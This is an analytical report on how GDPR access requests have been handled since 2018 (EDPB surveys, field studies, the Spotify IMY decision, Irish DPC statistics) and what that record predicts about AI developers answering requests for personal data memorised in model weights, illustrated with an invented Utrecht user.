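# GDPR access requests as a guide to how AI developers will handle personal data memorised in model weights

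## What an access request asks for and what a trained model stores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on how organisations may use information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including names, phone numbers, and much that nobody would think of as private. Article 15 gives people the right to make an access request, in which they ask any organisation what personal data it has about them and get a copy.

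Eight years of GDPR access requests have left a record of late replies, partial replies, complaints and court rulings, nearly all of it about data in files and databases. Companies that develop AI models get access requests too, but some of what a model can output about a person comes from the numbers that training produced rather than from a file. Whether the old record is a guide to the new requests depends on what the law entitles a person to and what a model physically contains.

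### Confirmation, copy, explanation

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires an organisation to confirm, on request, whether it is processing personal data about a person. Storing the data counts as processing. If it is processing such data, the organisation must give the person access by providing a copy. It must also tell them the purposes of the processing, the kinds of data involved, who receives the data, how long it expects to keep them, the person's rights to correction, erasure and objection, and their right to complain to a regulator. If it uses automated decision-making, it must disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic.

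If the organisation did not collect the data from the person, it must also provide "any available information as to their source". This matters more to an AI developer than to a shop, because most people who appear in training text did not supply it themselves. But the requirement covers only "available" information, so a developer that kept no record of which web page a passage came from has little to disclose.

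The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance. According to the EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short summary of its guidelines, people should get the actual data, not just a summary of it, and the data should be complete and up to date at the time of the request. They don't need to use a special form or give a reason, and the first copy is free however much it costs to produce. An organisation that has checked and found nothing can reply that it processes no data about the person. Somebody can verify that answer for a database by running the query again, but nobody can verify it for a trained model, at least not in the same way.

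There are limits. A copy must not harm the rights of other people, and an organisation may refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request.

Article 12(3) requires the organisation to answer without undue delay and within one month at the latest. It can add two months if the request is complex, but it must tell the person within the first month. Many organisations take the full three months, according to *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the right of access*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy. The EDPB wrote in those 2022 draft guidelines that the extension "should not be overused" and that great effort alone does not make a request complex. An AI developer with an enormous body of text to search would presumably argue that the request is complex, but on the draft's reasoning the work of searching would not be enough by itself.

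The wording of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, so talks on a final text could not start.

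### Who answers, and where a complaint goes

Lena Hartog, an invented person, lives in Utrecht, pays for a chatbot subscription, and is secretary of a rowing club whose website gives her mobile number. The company behind the chatbot trains its own models and has its main European office in Dublin.

The controller must answer Lena's request. *The Right of Access*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes controllers as "those who decide how and why data are processed". For Lena's subscription, that is the company. The same test applies to training a model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that whoever independently decides which datasets to train on, or how to prepare them, may be a controller, so Lena writes to the developer.

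If the company doesn't answer by the deadline, or its answer seems incomplete, she can complain to the Dutch data protection authority for free. Under the GDPR section headed *Competence, tasks and powers*, the authority must investigate her complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell her the outcome within a reasonable period. On paper, authorities can order a company to comply with an access request, reprimand it, fine it, or ban the processing.

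However, the Dutch authority will not normally use them. When a company processes data across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment acts as lead authority and is the company's only point of contact for that processing. Lena's complaint therefore goes to the Irish authority. The Dutch authority could handle it only if it concerned only an establishment in the Netherlands or substantially affected only people there, and even then the Irish authority would have three weeks to decide whether to take it over. The lead authority prepares a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. A developer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority acts on its own territory.

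How long this process takes has depended largely on national procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets common time limits for complaints lodged after 2 April 2027. Lena must put her request to the company before she complains. The Dutch authority then has six weeks to pass the complaint on, and the Irish authority has six weeks to confirm that it is in charge. The draft decision is due 15 months later, and the Irish authority can extend that deadline once, by up to 12 months, in an exceptionally complex case. With the extension, the draft can take close to two and a half years, and a step that an authority takes late is still valid.

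An authority can also close a complaint early if it establishes, on evidence, that the alleged infringement has ended and the complainant does not object within four weeks. This resembles amicable resolution, an existing practice in which an authority treats the dispute as settled without deciding whether the company broke the law. A company that sends the missing data only after the complaint could end the case this way, though the lead authority may still pursue the matter on its own initiative. According to the regulation's preamble, this procedure is for cases where the complainant can assess the proposed outcome. Lena can compare an export of her account with what she remembers typing into it, but it is much less clear how she would assess a company's statement about what its model contains.

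### Four places for one phone number

Lena typed her number into a form when she signed up. It is now stored in a database row with her name and email address, and an employee or a script can retrieve that row using her account. As Yeong points out in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, such systems keep each record intact and linked to the individual, and rights such as correction and erasure depend on this. Some services have automated access requests with a download button.

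The number may also be in the training data, the text from which the company trained its model. Developers rely on large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. If the program that gathered the pages copied the rowing club's site, the data includes Lena's number, in the middle of a paragraph about membership fees. No column marks it as a phone number and no key links it to her, but the developer can search the text for the digits once it has them from Lena's account or her letter.

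Such a search is less reliable than a lookup. The club may have written the number with a country code, spaces or a dash, and a search for one form misses the others. A search for her name also returns every other Lena Hartog. When the search does find her data, the developer can copy out the passage, along with the web address if it kept one. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), controllers should work out before any request arrives which databases they will need to check. There is no technical reason a developer can't include its training data among them. If it deleted the text after training, there is nothing left to search, although the model remains.

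A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or fragments of words; "reacting" may split into "re", "act" and "ing". Each token has an ID and its own row of numbers. GPT-Legal, the model that Yeong uses as an illustration, has 128,256 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, or about 525 million numbers in total. The model's weights are all of its adjustable numbers, including these and the ones in the network layers that carry out the rest of the calculation.

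Before training, the model's weights are arbitrary and its predictions are useless. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model calculate probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across all the training data, and then the developer freezes the weights. The finished model consists of the weights, the list of tokens and a fairly small program to run them, and does not include the rowing club's page.

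A model mostly learns general patterns from its training data, for instance that Dutch mobile numbers begin with 06 and that a contact page puts a name before a number. Sometimes it also retains specific details. Suppose Lena's number splits into four tokens, and that after the words "Lena Hartog, secretary, tel." the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. It then produces the whole number with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. A model that had learned only the general patterns would produce the right eight digits after the 06 about once in a hundred million tries. The difference is due to memorisation, which means that the weights retain enough specific information from the training data to reproduce the number.

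Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models can memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word. That range is too wide to tell Lena much. It is more useful to know that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that recurs often in the training data. Yeong's example is Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, whose address at 38 Oxley Road ChatGPT can give without searching the web. A model is much less likely to memorise a number that appears on one club page, though the likelihood rises if a dozen online directories have copied the page.

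Yeong considers memorisation less significant than this suggests, arguing that a model paraphrases personal data instead of reproducing it verbatim, does so inconsistently, and does not store the association between a person and their details. The claim about paraphrase does not fit the estimates of word-for-word memorisation, and it offers no reassurance about phone numbers, which are either right or wrong. The claim about association is hard to reconcile with the Oxley Road example, since something in the weights must connect that name to that address. Yeong's distinction between retrieving a record and generating a probable continuation does hold up, and it is the one that matters for an access request.

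Nobody can point to the weights that hold Lena's number, because the same weights help produce many other outputs. Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on GPT-J 6B, which completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". They used an editing tool to change that answer. The model then completed the targeted sentence with the new name and answered an unrelated prompt as before, but it still gave the old name in response to a related prompt. The fact was evidently not stored in one place where they could overwrite it. They write that evidence that a model has stored something can so far come only from comparing inputs with outputs.

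So the developer can only test. It can give the model text that should lead up to the number and check whether the number follows, or how probable the model makes it. Some methods are more sensitive than others, but with any of them, the right digits appearing is strong evidence that the model has memorised the number, while their absence after twenty prompts doesn't rule it out, because another prompt might have worked.

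Finally, the number may be in the model's outputs. If somebody asked the chatbot how to reach the rowing club and it replied with Lena's number, the reply may survive in a conversation log, which the developer can search like any other text. But that reply is weak evidence that the weights store the number, because the chatbot may have looked it up on the web or the user may have pasted it in. The number's absence from the outputs proves little either, since a developer can add an output filter, which is software that blocks certain answers without changing the model weights. Yeong recommends such filters as a safeguard. A filter would keep Lena's number from other users, but it would also remove her easiest way to check what the model can produce.

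### What the record could predict

When Lena asks an AI developer for her data, how much of what happens next could she have predicted from how other controllers and their regulators have handled access requests since 2018? There are five things to look for in those cases.

1. Whether the reply comes on time. The month runs for an AI developer exactly as it does for a bank.
2. How widely the controller searches. A developer can export Lena's account in minutes and never look at the training data.
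3. Whether the controller explains the gaps. It might tell her that it did not test the weights, and why, or it might let her assume that the export is everything.
4. What the authority does after a complaint, which could be an order or a fine, or an amicable resolution with no finding.
5. Whether anyone can find the data at all.

Past behaviour is at least the right kind of evidence for how promptly developers will reply, how widely they will search, how candid they will be about gaps and how regulators will follow up, because these all depend on how people in organisations behave. Whether anyone can find a phone number in model weights is a technical question, and a bank's experience with its customer database may have no bearing on it. It is also uncertain whether the developer would owe Lena an answer about the weights, because regulators disagree on whether weights legally contain personal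 data. Even a developer that answers on time and searches every database it owns may not know whether its reply is complete if it has no reliable test for Lena's number.

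## The 2024 check of 1,185 organisations by 30 authorities

Each year the EDPB picks a subject for its members to investigate together, and for 2024 it picked access requests. Thirty data protection authorities took part, of which eleven opened formal investigations and nineteen began by gathering facts. They agreed on one questionnaire in English and translated it into 18 languages, and each authority decided which controllers should get it.

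### Who answered

The authorities contacted 13,893 controllers and heard back from 1,185, or about 8.5 percent. Half of these were public bodies, and the most common sectors were health, finance and education. The authorities in Slovenia, Bulgaria and the Netherlands each contacted thousands of controllers and had low response rates, which lowered the overall rate. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Hungary contacted about a dozen each. Every controller answered when an authority had opened a formal investigation.

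The EDPB suggests that some controllers did not reply because they feared prompting an investigation, and others because they had no procedure for handling or recording access requests. Such controllers presumably handle requests worse than those that filled in the long form, so the results are likely to be too favourable.

The controllers that did answer reported on themselves. Some authorities asked for internal documents and checked the answers against them, but others did not, and a few let controllers reply anonymously. Controllers were asked for only an approximate number of requests in the questionnaire, which the EDPB (2025) annexed to its findings.

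Eleven authorities rated compliance "high", one "very high" and seven "average". None gave an overall rating of low. Ten declined to generalise because they had too few answers or the answers varied too much. Lithuania's authority gave two contradictory answers, and the EDPB left it out of the count. The tally counts each authority equally, so a rating from Estonia, which had asked a handful of insurance companies, would weigh as much as one from the Netherlands.

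About 74 percent of the respondents reported ten or fewer access requests in 2023. Many authorities found this surprising, since a few of these controllers were large and others had been the subject of complaints. People may not know about the right, or may use it only when they are already in a dispute. Staff may also fail to recognise access requests, or nobody may keep a central count. The EDPB thinks the true number was probably higher. Either way, a controller that remembers only three requests in a year is mostly describing how it would handle future requests.

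### What the replies left out

The EDPB lists seven problems, and the one that matters most for AI developers is how narrowly controllers search. Some look only in the databases they use most. Others send a pre-set package without checking for anything else about the person. Some exclude whole types of material, such as backups, non-text files, or metadata (such as the time and place of a photo). One authority found a controller that left out pseudonymised data (records with a code instead of a name). Another found that some controllers never include their own correspondence with the person.

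The EDPB says that Article 15 covers all the personal data a controller processes about a person, and that generally only that person can narrow the request. The controller cannot limit its reply to what it considers important or finds easy to compile. A pre-set export of Lena's chatbot account would be limited in this way. It would contain her email address and conversations but nothing from the rowing club's page, even if the developer still had a copy of that page and could find it with a text search.

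Several authorities also noticed that controllers let short-lived data expire after receiving a request but before replying to it. If Lena's developer deletes conversation logs after a few weeks and is slow to reply, it could lose the log in which a stranger asked for the club secretary's number and got it.

Generic answers were another problem. A controller has to explain its purposes, recipients and storage periods as they apply to the person asking, but many just pointed to their privacy policy. A large number named only categories of recipients unless the person asked for names. Storage periods were often too general to tell anyone how long a particular piece of data would be kept. If a developer told Lena it trains on "publicly available text", that would be a similar answer, because it would be true for millions of people and wouldn't tell her whether the club's page was in the training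 data.

Controllers also applied the exceptions too broadly. Some refused requests as manifestly unfounded or excessive merely because they were imprecise or expensive to answer, or because the controller suspected that the person wanted the data for another purpose. Some withheld entire videos to avoid blurring other people's faces. Others relied on exceptions from laws about different kinds of information, including rules on commercial secrecy. Some gave inadequate reasons, such as that the data was "irrelevant to the data subject". The EDPB accepts that requests can be expensive to answer, but it says the right of access has no general exception for disproportionate effort. The Croatian authority had already fined a bank €146,667 for refusing to provide a copy.

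Controllers show the same habit with erasure requests, in which people ask for their data to be deleted. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), a study of enforcement decisions, counts 41 cases in which regulators found that a controller had misread the GDPR's own exemptions. An AI developer would most naturally object on grounds of cost and commercial secrecy, so this part of the record probably applies to AI developers too.

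A related tactic is to ask the person to be more specific. A controller that processes a large quantity of data about somebody may do this, but the authorities found controllers doing it by default, sometimes before searching their databases. Some would not continue until the person replied. A developer could sensibly ask Lena how the club writes her phone number. Under the EDPB's guidance, it would also have to tell her which of its activities might involve her data, including training.

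Some controllers put up barriers at the start, such as compulsory web forms or demands for identity documents with every request. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) compared the replies that five workers got from the outsourcing companies Teleperformance and Sama. Teleperformance answered one request with a new procedure whose link was broken, and its form was tied to a no-reply address, so the workers could not use it to query an incomplete answer.

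The last two problems are more administrative. Many controllers, especially small ones, had no written procedure for access requests. Controllers also set very different periods for keeping the correspondence afterwards, ranging from 3 to 45 years in Czechia.

### What happened when researchers sent requests

Several groups have tested controllers by sending them access requests and counting the responses. Urban, Tatang and colleagues, in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, wrote to companies that had tracked their browser and quoted the identifiers those companies had stored in it. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, sent requests to the makers of apps popular in Germany. Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR*, opened accounts on popular websites and used them for a while so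 that the sites would have data to disclose. The most recent count, *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers the access requests connected with the group's own legal cases.

| Study | Who got the requests | When | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban and colleagues | 38 companies that track people online | June and September 2018 | 55% gave information in time; 34% sent a copy of the data in time |
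| Kröger and colleagues | Makers of 225 apps | Three rounds, 2015 to 2019 | 15–53% fulfilled the request, depending on the round; 19–26% were unreachable or silent |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 326 controllers, mostly websites | From May 2019 | 65% sent data; 28% neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days; 4% refused |
| noyb | Companies in its own cases, 121 requests | 2018 to 2026 | 16.5% satisfactory; 53.7% incomplete; almost 30% unanswered |

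These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The 65 percent in the website study includes every controller that sent any data, and Bufalieri and colleagues thought most of what they received was obvious. Every online shop returned a list of purchases, but only one returned their searches on its site. In some cases they asked the same company for both a copy under Article 15 and an export under the GDPR's separate right to data portability. The export contained much more, including details of every session. So 65 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of complete replies.

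In the same study, 89 percent of the 212 controllers that sent data kept to the GDPR's time limits, and the average reply took 16.4 days. But only about 58 percent of all 326 controllers sent data on time. *Let My Data Go* (2026) describes a similar pattern among data brokers in California, under a different law. Most of the brokers that answered did so within days, and very few answered late. Controllers seem to reply fairly promptly or not at all, so someone who has heard nothing by the deadline should probably not expect a reply.

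Only the app study repeated its test over several years. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020) counted a response as acceptable if the company sent the data or credibly showed that it no longer had any. Acceptable responses fell from 53 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2019, although the researchers had expected the GDPR to improve them. Perhaps companies were paying more attention in the year the law took effect, but the figures can't confirm that. Kröger and colleagues also found deceptive or misleading statements in 7 to 13 percent of cases, and 27 percent of their accounts disappeared during the study, mostly without proper notice of what would happen to the data.

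The noyb figure is very low and should be discounted the most. The group brings complaints against companies, and a bad reply to an access request is often a reason to complain, so its files contain more bad replies than an ordinary sample would. It published the count while campaigning against a proposal in the Digital Omnibus to restrict access requests to data protection purposes. It included at most two requests per company to limit the distortion. The group also argues that people without lawyers, or without the stamina to send several reminders, would do worse than its clients. That may well be true, but it does not correct for how the cases were selected.

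Even without noyb's figure, the field studies' results are much worse than the authorities' ratings of "average" to "high" suggest. The authorities mostly asked about procedures, and an organisation can have a good procedure that its staff don't follow. They also surveyed different organisations, half of them public bodies. The researchers wrote to websites, app makers and advertising companies. An AI developer has more in common with those companies than with a town council or a school, so the field studies are probably the better guide to what Lena would receive. Their main weakness is age, since the three academic studies finished sending requests six or seven years ago.

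### Large controllers and automated exports

The authorities generally found better compliance among large controllers and those that received many requests. The EDPB explains that an organisation with a steady flow of requests has a reason to write down a procedure, train staff and buy software that warns them about deadlines. In a small organisation the job may fall to one person, and the request waits if that person is ill or on holiday. Some large controllers also let people download their data themselves at any time, which handles both the deadline and the identity check.

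A survey of data protection professionals in noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* is consistent with this. More than 70 percent said that access requests cause them "some", "little" or no work. According to noyb, most companies hardly ever get one, while large technology companies, data brokers and credit agencies get many and automate their replies. An AI company with millions of users belongs in the second group, so it has good reason to build a download button, and Lena should expect her account data on time. This is only a tendency, because noyb also reports that Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, had a response rate of zero in 2022.

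The authorities, however, credited large controllers mainly with better processes and documentation. A ticketing system can show that a reply went out on day 20, but not whether anyone looked in the right places. Automation may even make omissions harder to notice, because if a database is left out when the export is set up, every user's file has the same gap.

*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such gaps. In late 2024 the researchers ran automated accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for nearly thirty sessions each. In each session, the software watched 20 to 25 short videos, liked some of them at random, and logged what it did. The researchers then requested the accounts' data and compared it with their logs. TikTok's files contained all the logged activity, and YouTube's contained 99.5 percent of it. Instagram's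 contained all the activity from the home feed and the likes from the separate reels feed, but no record of the videos watched in the reels feed.

Instagram may have left this out, or it may not keep a list of the reels somebody has watched. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they knew what the account had done but not what Instagram had stored. The explanations were easier to judge. None of the three companies' files included the purposes of the processing, how long the company would keep the data, or who else received it. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be on the companies' policy pages, but the authorities had criticised generic answers of that kind.

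Repeating an access request years later can also reveal that the first reply was incomplete. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) compared the replies two long-standing users got from seven large online services in November 2018 and November 2023. Amazon's later reply had 44 new files with old content, some of it from 2012, and Apple's had new folders with data from as far back as 2011. They conclude that both companies had left data out in 2018. Microsoft's replies were plainly incomplete in both years. The 2018 reply was a short extract about Skype, and the 2023 one lacked even the account's registration data.

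Two users are too few to say how common this is, though a standardised export presumably omits the same data for everybody. Pöhn and Gruschka could not confirm that any of the seven services had sent everything, because an outsider can only show that something is missing. In Amazon's case, only a later version of the export revealed the omission. If companies with ordinary databases and years of practice leave data out of an export of a customer's own account, an AI developer's export is unlikely to include training data unconnected to the account.

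### Backups and anonymised data

In 2025, 32 authorities repeated the exercise for the right to erasure, and 764 of the 7,943 controllers they contacted replied. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average" and only a few as "high". This was lower than the rating for access requests, but the comparison is not very informative because the sample was different and had the same weaknesses. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years.

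The erasure findings are useful here because a controller has to find data before it can delete it, and the authorities asked about places where that is difficult, such as backups. Half the authorities had concerns about how controllers handle erasure in backups. Many controllers excluded them by default and gave no justification. Some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, and some said they could not change part of a backup that they had to preserve as a whole.

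The EDPB has some sympathy with this, since altering a backup can damage the copy needed to restore the system. It says a controller that leaves a backup unaltered should record erasure requests and, as far as possible, reapply them if it restores the backup. An output filter on a chatbot is similar in that it acts only when somebody uses the model.

Like a backup, model weights can preserve data the developer has deleted elsewhere, and changing one person's data may disturb the rest. But a company can restore a backup and read Lena's row, whereas no procedure turns weights back into the rowing club's page. Backups also usually expire on a schedule, while a model's weights stay the same for as long as the developer keeps that version. The technical problem is therefore harder with weights, and the record on backups is a poor guide to what a developer could find. It seems quite a good guide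 to how developers will behave, because controllers left out backups without explanation even though they could have opened them, and a developer has a better excuse for leaving out the weights.

The authorities also found that many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting it. This is legitimate if nobody can still identify the person, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. In several countries, though, controllers had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. The EDPB reports that some mid-sized controllers used strong methods while some large ones used weak masking. Large organisations are better at meeting deadlines, but this advantage does not seem to extend to technical problems of this kind.

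Urban and colleagues had found the same mistake in online advertising, where some companies described their data as anonymous even though it was linked to an identifier for a particular browser. An AI developer has a similar incentive to call its model anonymous, since an anonymous model would contain no personal data to search for or hand over. Controllers have often been wrong about this with ordinary records, so Lena would have good reason to ask what tests the developer had run before calling its model anonymous.

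## What followed incomplete answers in the Spotify case and in Irish complaints

Several Spotify users complained soon after the GDPR took effect about how the company had handled their access requests. Spotify has its main EU establishment in Sweden, so the complaints went to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which issued a long formal decision about what Spotify had sent and should have sent.

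### Spotify's three layers

On 10 October 2018 a user requested his data through Spotify's Download Your Data tool, and he had a file eight days later. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about several streaming services on 18 January 2019, and filed the one about Spotify in Austria, according to *Spotify gets fine of € 5 Million for GDPR violations*, a post by the digital rights network EDRi. IMY's *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023) does not name noyb, but the Austrian complaint it covers appears to be the same one. The user said that data was missing, that Spotify had explained nothing about how it used the data, and that only a machine could read the file.

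Spotify had divided its users' data into three layers. The first, supplied by the download tool, was the data Spotify thought would interest people most, such as playlists, the past year's streaming history and searches, and payment details. The second was technical log files, which Spotify's systems store under each user's ID. Users had to request these through a web form or customer service, and they took two to four weeks to arrive. The third was anything else a user specifically asked for, such as a longer listening history or an old email exchange with the company. Spotify argued that this system let it answer requests quickly on a large scale. It had answered 753,575 access requests between 25 May 2018 and 30 June 2019.

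IMY accepted the use of layers and thought they could make a large amount of data easier to take in. But the controller has to make clear that the layers exist, what each contains and how to get it, and the person must be able to request all of them from the start. IMY found that Spotify's procedures met these requirements between June 2019 and May 2022, but not at the time of the Austrian user's request.

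Spotify said that it had described the tool as providing only "most" of the data, and that the user could have asked customer service for the rest. IMY called the option of asking customer service irrelevant, because the user would first have had to know that there was more data. People who make access requests usually don't know what data a company holds, and may mistake a selection for all of it. If it is unclear how much data someone wants, the controller should assume that they want everything.

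This also affects the deadline. A Dutch complainant used the download tool on 27 May 2018, two days after the GDPR began to apply. He found the file incomplete, asked for the log files on 11 June and got them on 17 July. Spotify counted 36 days from the 11 June request and thought it was in time because it had told him on 6 July that it needed longer. IMY counted from 27 May, which made the 6 July notice nine days late. On the same reasoning, if a developer sends Lena her account export and waits for her to ask about training data, its one-month deadline may already be running.

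A third complainant, in Denmark, said that Spotify had never answered his request. IMY found no failing in that case and left it to the Danish authority to reject the complaint.

### Log files and general explanations

Spotify sent the Dutch complainant log files in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data, without explaining the labels. Some fields were still encrypted, which Spotify said was a mistake. Since 2019 it has sent a "Read Me First" file that describes each field.

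IMY wrote that an average user would struggle with the codes and numbers in such files, and that sending them without an explanation would not satisfy the GDPR. People are entitled to the data a controller actually processes, so the controller has to explain that data rather than simplify it. IMY accepted that users might still need to make some effort, and it considered JSON readable enough for humans.

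Spotify provided its detailed description of the log files in English unless a user asked for a translation. Spotify said the files changed so often that it would have to send the description to translators several times a month. Only two of about 340,000 requests for log files had led to a request for a translation. IMY replied that if Spotify could translate the description on request, it could have done so beforehand, at least as far as users needed it to understand their data.

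This approach would work well enough for a conversation log or a passage of training data. It is hard to apply to model weights because nobody could write a guide to which of the numbers concern Lena. IMY had no reason to consider such a case, but its reasoning suggests that a copy of the weights would not be an adequate answer.

The other general failing was in the explanations that Article 15 requires alongside the copy. Spotify gave every user the same text, which listed purposes, sources and recipients by type of data. But the types had names like "user data" and "use data", and several had no description of what they included, so users could not work out which purposes applied to which data. Spotify said it kept data for 90 days by default, or longer if it had a "legitimate business reason". It did not make clear whether a particular user's data had left the EU, or which countries it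 had gone to.

IMY accepted that a standardised service can use a general text if readers can easily tell which parts apply to them. Letting readers ask customer service did not make up for an unclear text, although IMY later counted this in Spotify's favour when setting the fine.

### What IMY punished and what it did not check

IMY fined Spotify 58 million kronor, or about €5 million, for the general explanations and the English-only description. The fine was roughly one percent of the maximum, which IMY calculated from the parent company's turnover. IMY considered the failings to be of low seriousness overall. It credited Spotify for the work it had put into its procedures, and noted that detailed European guidance on access requests had not existed until 2022.

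IMY fined Spotify for unclear explanations but only reprimanded it for the incomplete copies. It treated the omissions as minor because both complainants had received some of their data on time, and the Austrian complainant had never told Spotify that he was dissatisfied. IMY also ordered Spotify to give him all his data within a month of the decision becoming final.

IMY also did not verify what data Spotify held about its users, or even compare the copies with the company's own records of its processing. Spotify said the three layers together covered everything, with a few exceptions, and IMY did not test this. This seriously limits what the case can predict about AI developers. Spotify had ordinary databases, and IMY still largely relied on the company's account of what was in them. An authority that works this way would be unlikely to search a developer's training data for Lena's number,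 and even less likely to test the model.

### Four years, a lawsuit and two appeals

IMY opened its investigation in June 2019, but for more than a year it examined only Spotify's general procedures. At the time, it used complaints to spot patterns and closed most of them with a standard letter. In 2020 Europe's data protection authorities began working out a common approach to complaints, and that November IMY added the three individual complaints to the case.

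After three years without a decision, the complainant formally asked for one, as Swedish law allows a party to do when an authority has taken more than six months. IMY refused, saying that it was investigating Spotify on its own initiative and that the complainant was not a party to the investigation. EDRi's *GDPR Rights in Sweden* describes how noyb appealed and the Stockholm administrative court ruled that excluding a person from the investigation of his own complaint was incompatible with the GDPR. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify fined $5.4m by Swedish privacy regulator* dates the ruling to November 2022.

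IMY issued its decision on 12 June 2023, almost four years and five months after noyb's complaint. A lawyer for noyb said the group had needed to sue to get it. The lawsuit may have been necessary, but Spotify was commenting on a draft on 20 December 2022, only weeks after the ruling, so IMY had probably done most of the work by then. IMY still had to consult the other authorities. The French authority objected to the draft, so IMY revised it and Spotify commented again.

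In November 2023, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (2023) overturned lower-court rulings that had blocked a similar appeal against IMY, the Swedish data protection authority. People can now appeal when IMY decides not to investigate their complaint further. According to noyb, IMY still acted like an ombudsman that can choose which complaints to pursue, and the group took it to court again.

Spotify appealed. According to the law firm CMS's guide *GDPR Enforcement in Sweden* (2025), the first court agreed that Spotify had broken the law, but to a lesser extent than IMY had found, and reduced the fine to 40 million kronor. Both sides then appealed. On 3 June 2025 the administrative court of appeal restored the fine to 58 million kronor, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. The court found that Spotify had not told users clearly enough how long it kept their data or how it protected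 data sent outside the EU. The ruling came more than six years after the complaint.

### From complaint to outcome in Ireland

Lena's complaint would go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and for many other large technology companies. The Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. These cases include requests for advice, and 3,385 of the total went on to its complaint-handling process. More people were using AI tools to write requests and complaints, which added to the paperwork and often produced inaccurate or invalid requests.

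When somebody reports a problem, the Irish authority generally contacts the organisation first, and it says this typically resolves the matter. If it doesn't, staff check that the problem concerns the person's own data, that there may have been an infringement, and that Ireland is the right place to complain. They then examine the complaint, and have considerable discretion over how far to take it. If an organisation ignores them, they may visit. They made 13 such visits in 2025, including to restaurants, a solicitor's office and a doctor's surgery, and found that some of the businesses had closed.

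The two sides can settle at any stage. If they don't, and the complaint concerns only Ireland, the authority can dismiss it, give advice, order the organisation to comply, or issue a reprimand. A cross-border complaint goes through the draft-decision procedure used in Sweden for the Spotify case.

Dismissals are fairly rare. The authority rejected or dismissed 53 cases in 2025, of which 34 were cross-border.

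Vodafone received a reprimand, a formal finding that it broke the law, after someone sent five access requests in four months to a company that handled data for Vodafone. That company never passed the requests on, and nobody answered them. A reprimand goes on the public record, and the authority takes it into account if the organisation offends again.

Fines come from separate, larger inquiries. According to *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025*, by the lawyer Marie McGinley (2026), four inquiry decisions in 2025 led to fines totalling €530.8 million. One fine against TikTok, over transfers of data to China and a lack of transparency, accounted for €530 million. Two of the others concerned security failures at educational bodies, and the third concerned a government department's use of facial images. None of the four fines was for mishandling an access request.

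Access requests were nevertheless the largest source of complaints. The authority received 1,280 complaints solely about access, which it puts at 42 percent of the total. That is about 38 percent of the 3,385 new complaints, so the authority's figure probably leaves out complaints under other laws, such as those about marketing emails. Organisations often failed to explain why they withheld information, and the authority wants them to list each document they withhold or redact and give the legal reason.

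The Irish data protection authority concluded 2,569 complaints of all kinds in 2025. Of these, 1,691 had arrived in earlier years and 878 arrived that year. The number of open complaints grew by about 800, so someone who complains to the authority may not get an answer within months.

Cross-border complaints usually end in settlement. The authority concluded 208 of them in 2025 and reported 163 amicable resolutions to the other authorities. According to McGinley, only six ended in a decision. These figures cover every kind of data protection complaint, and access complaints may settle more or less often than others. If Lena's complaint took the usual course, it would be settled without a ruling.

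### For and against settling

In an amicable resolution, the authority reminds the organisation of its obligations, and the organisation then typically sends the missing data or explains its response. If the complainant is satisfied, the complaint counts as withdrawn under section 109 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, and the authority makes no finding. The authority notifies the other authorities of cross-border settlements, and the EDPB publishes details.

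There is much to be said for this. Most people who complain about an access request presumably want the data more than a ruling, and may want it soon. The Irish authority found that most access complaints have another dispute behind them, such as one with an employer or about money. Data that arrives after that dispute has ended is of little use.

The Spotify complaints suggest that a formal decision can take years. The Dutch complainant requested his data again in July 2020 and received all of it within 21 days, decrypted and with an explanation. IMY's decision on his first request came almost three years later. In another case, IMY (2021) examined a request from December 2018 that had gone wrong because of a customer service adviser's mistake. Spotify made the data available in June 2021, but the user never downloaded it.

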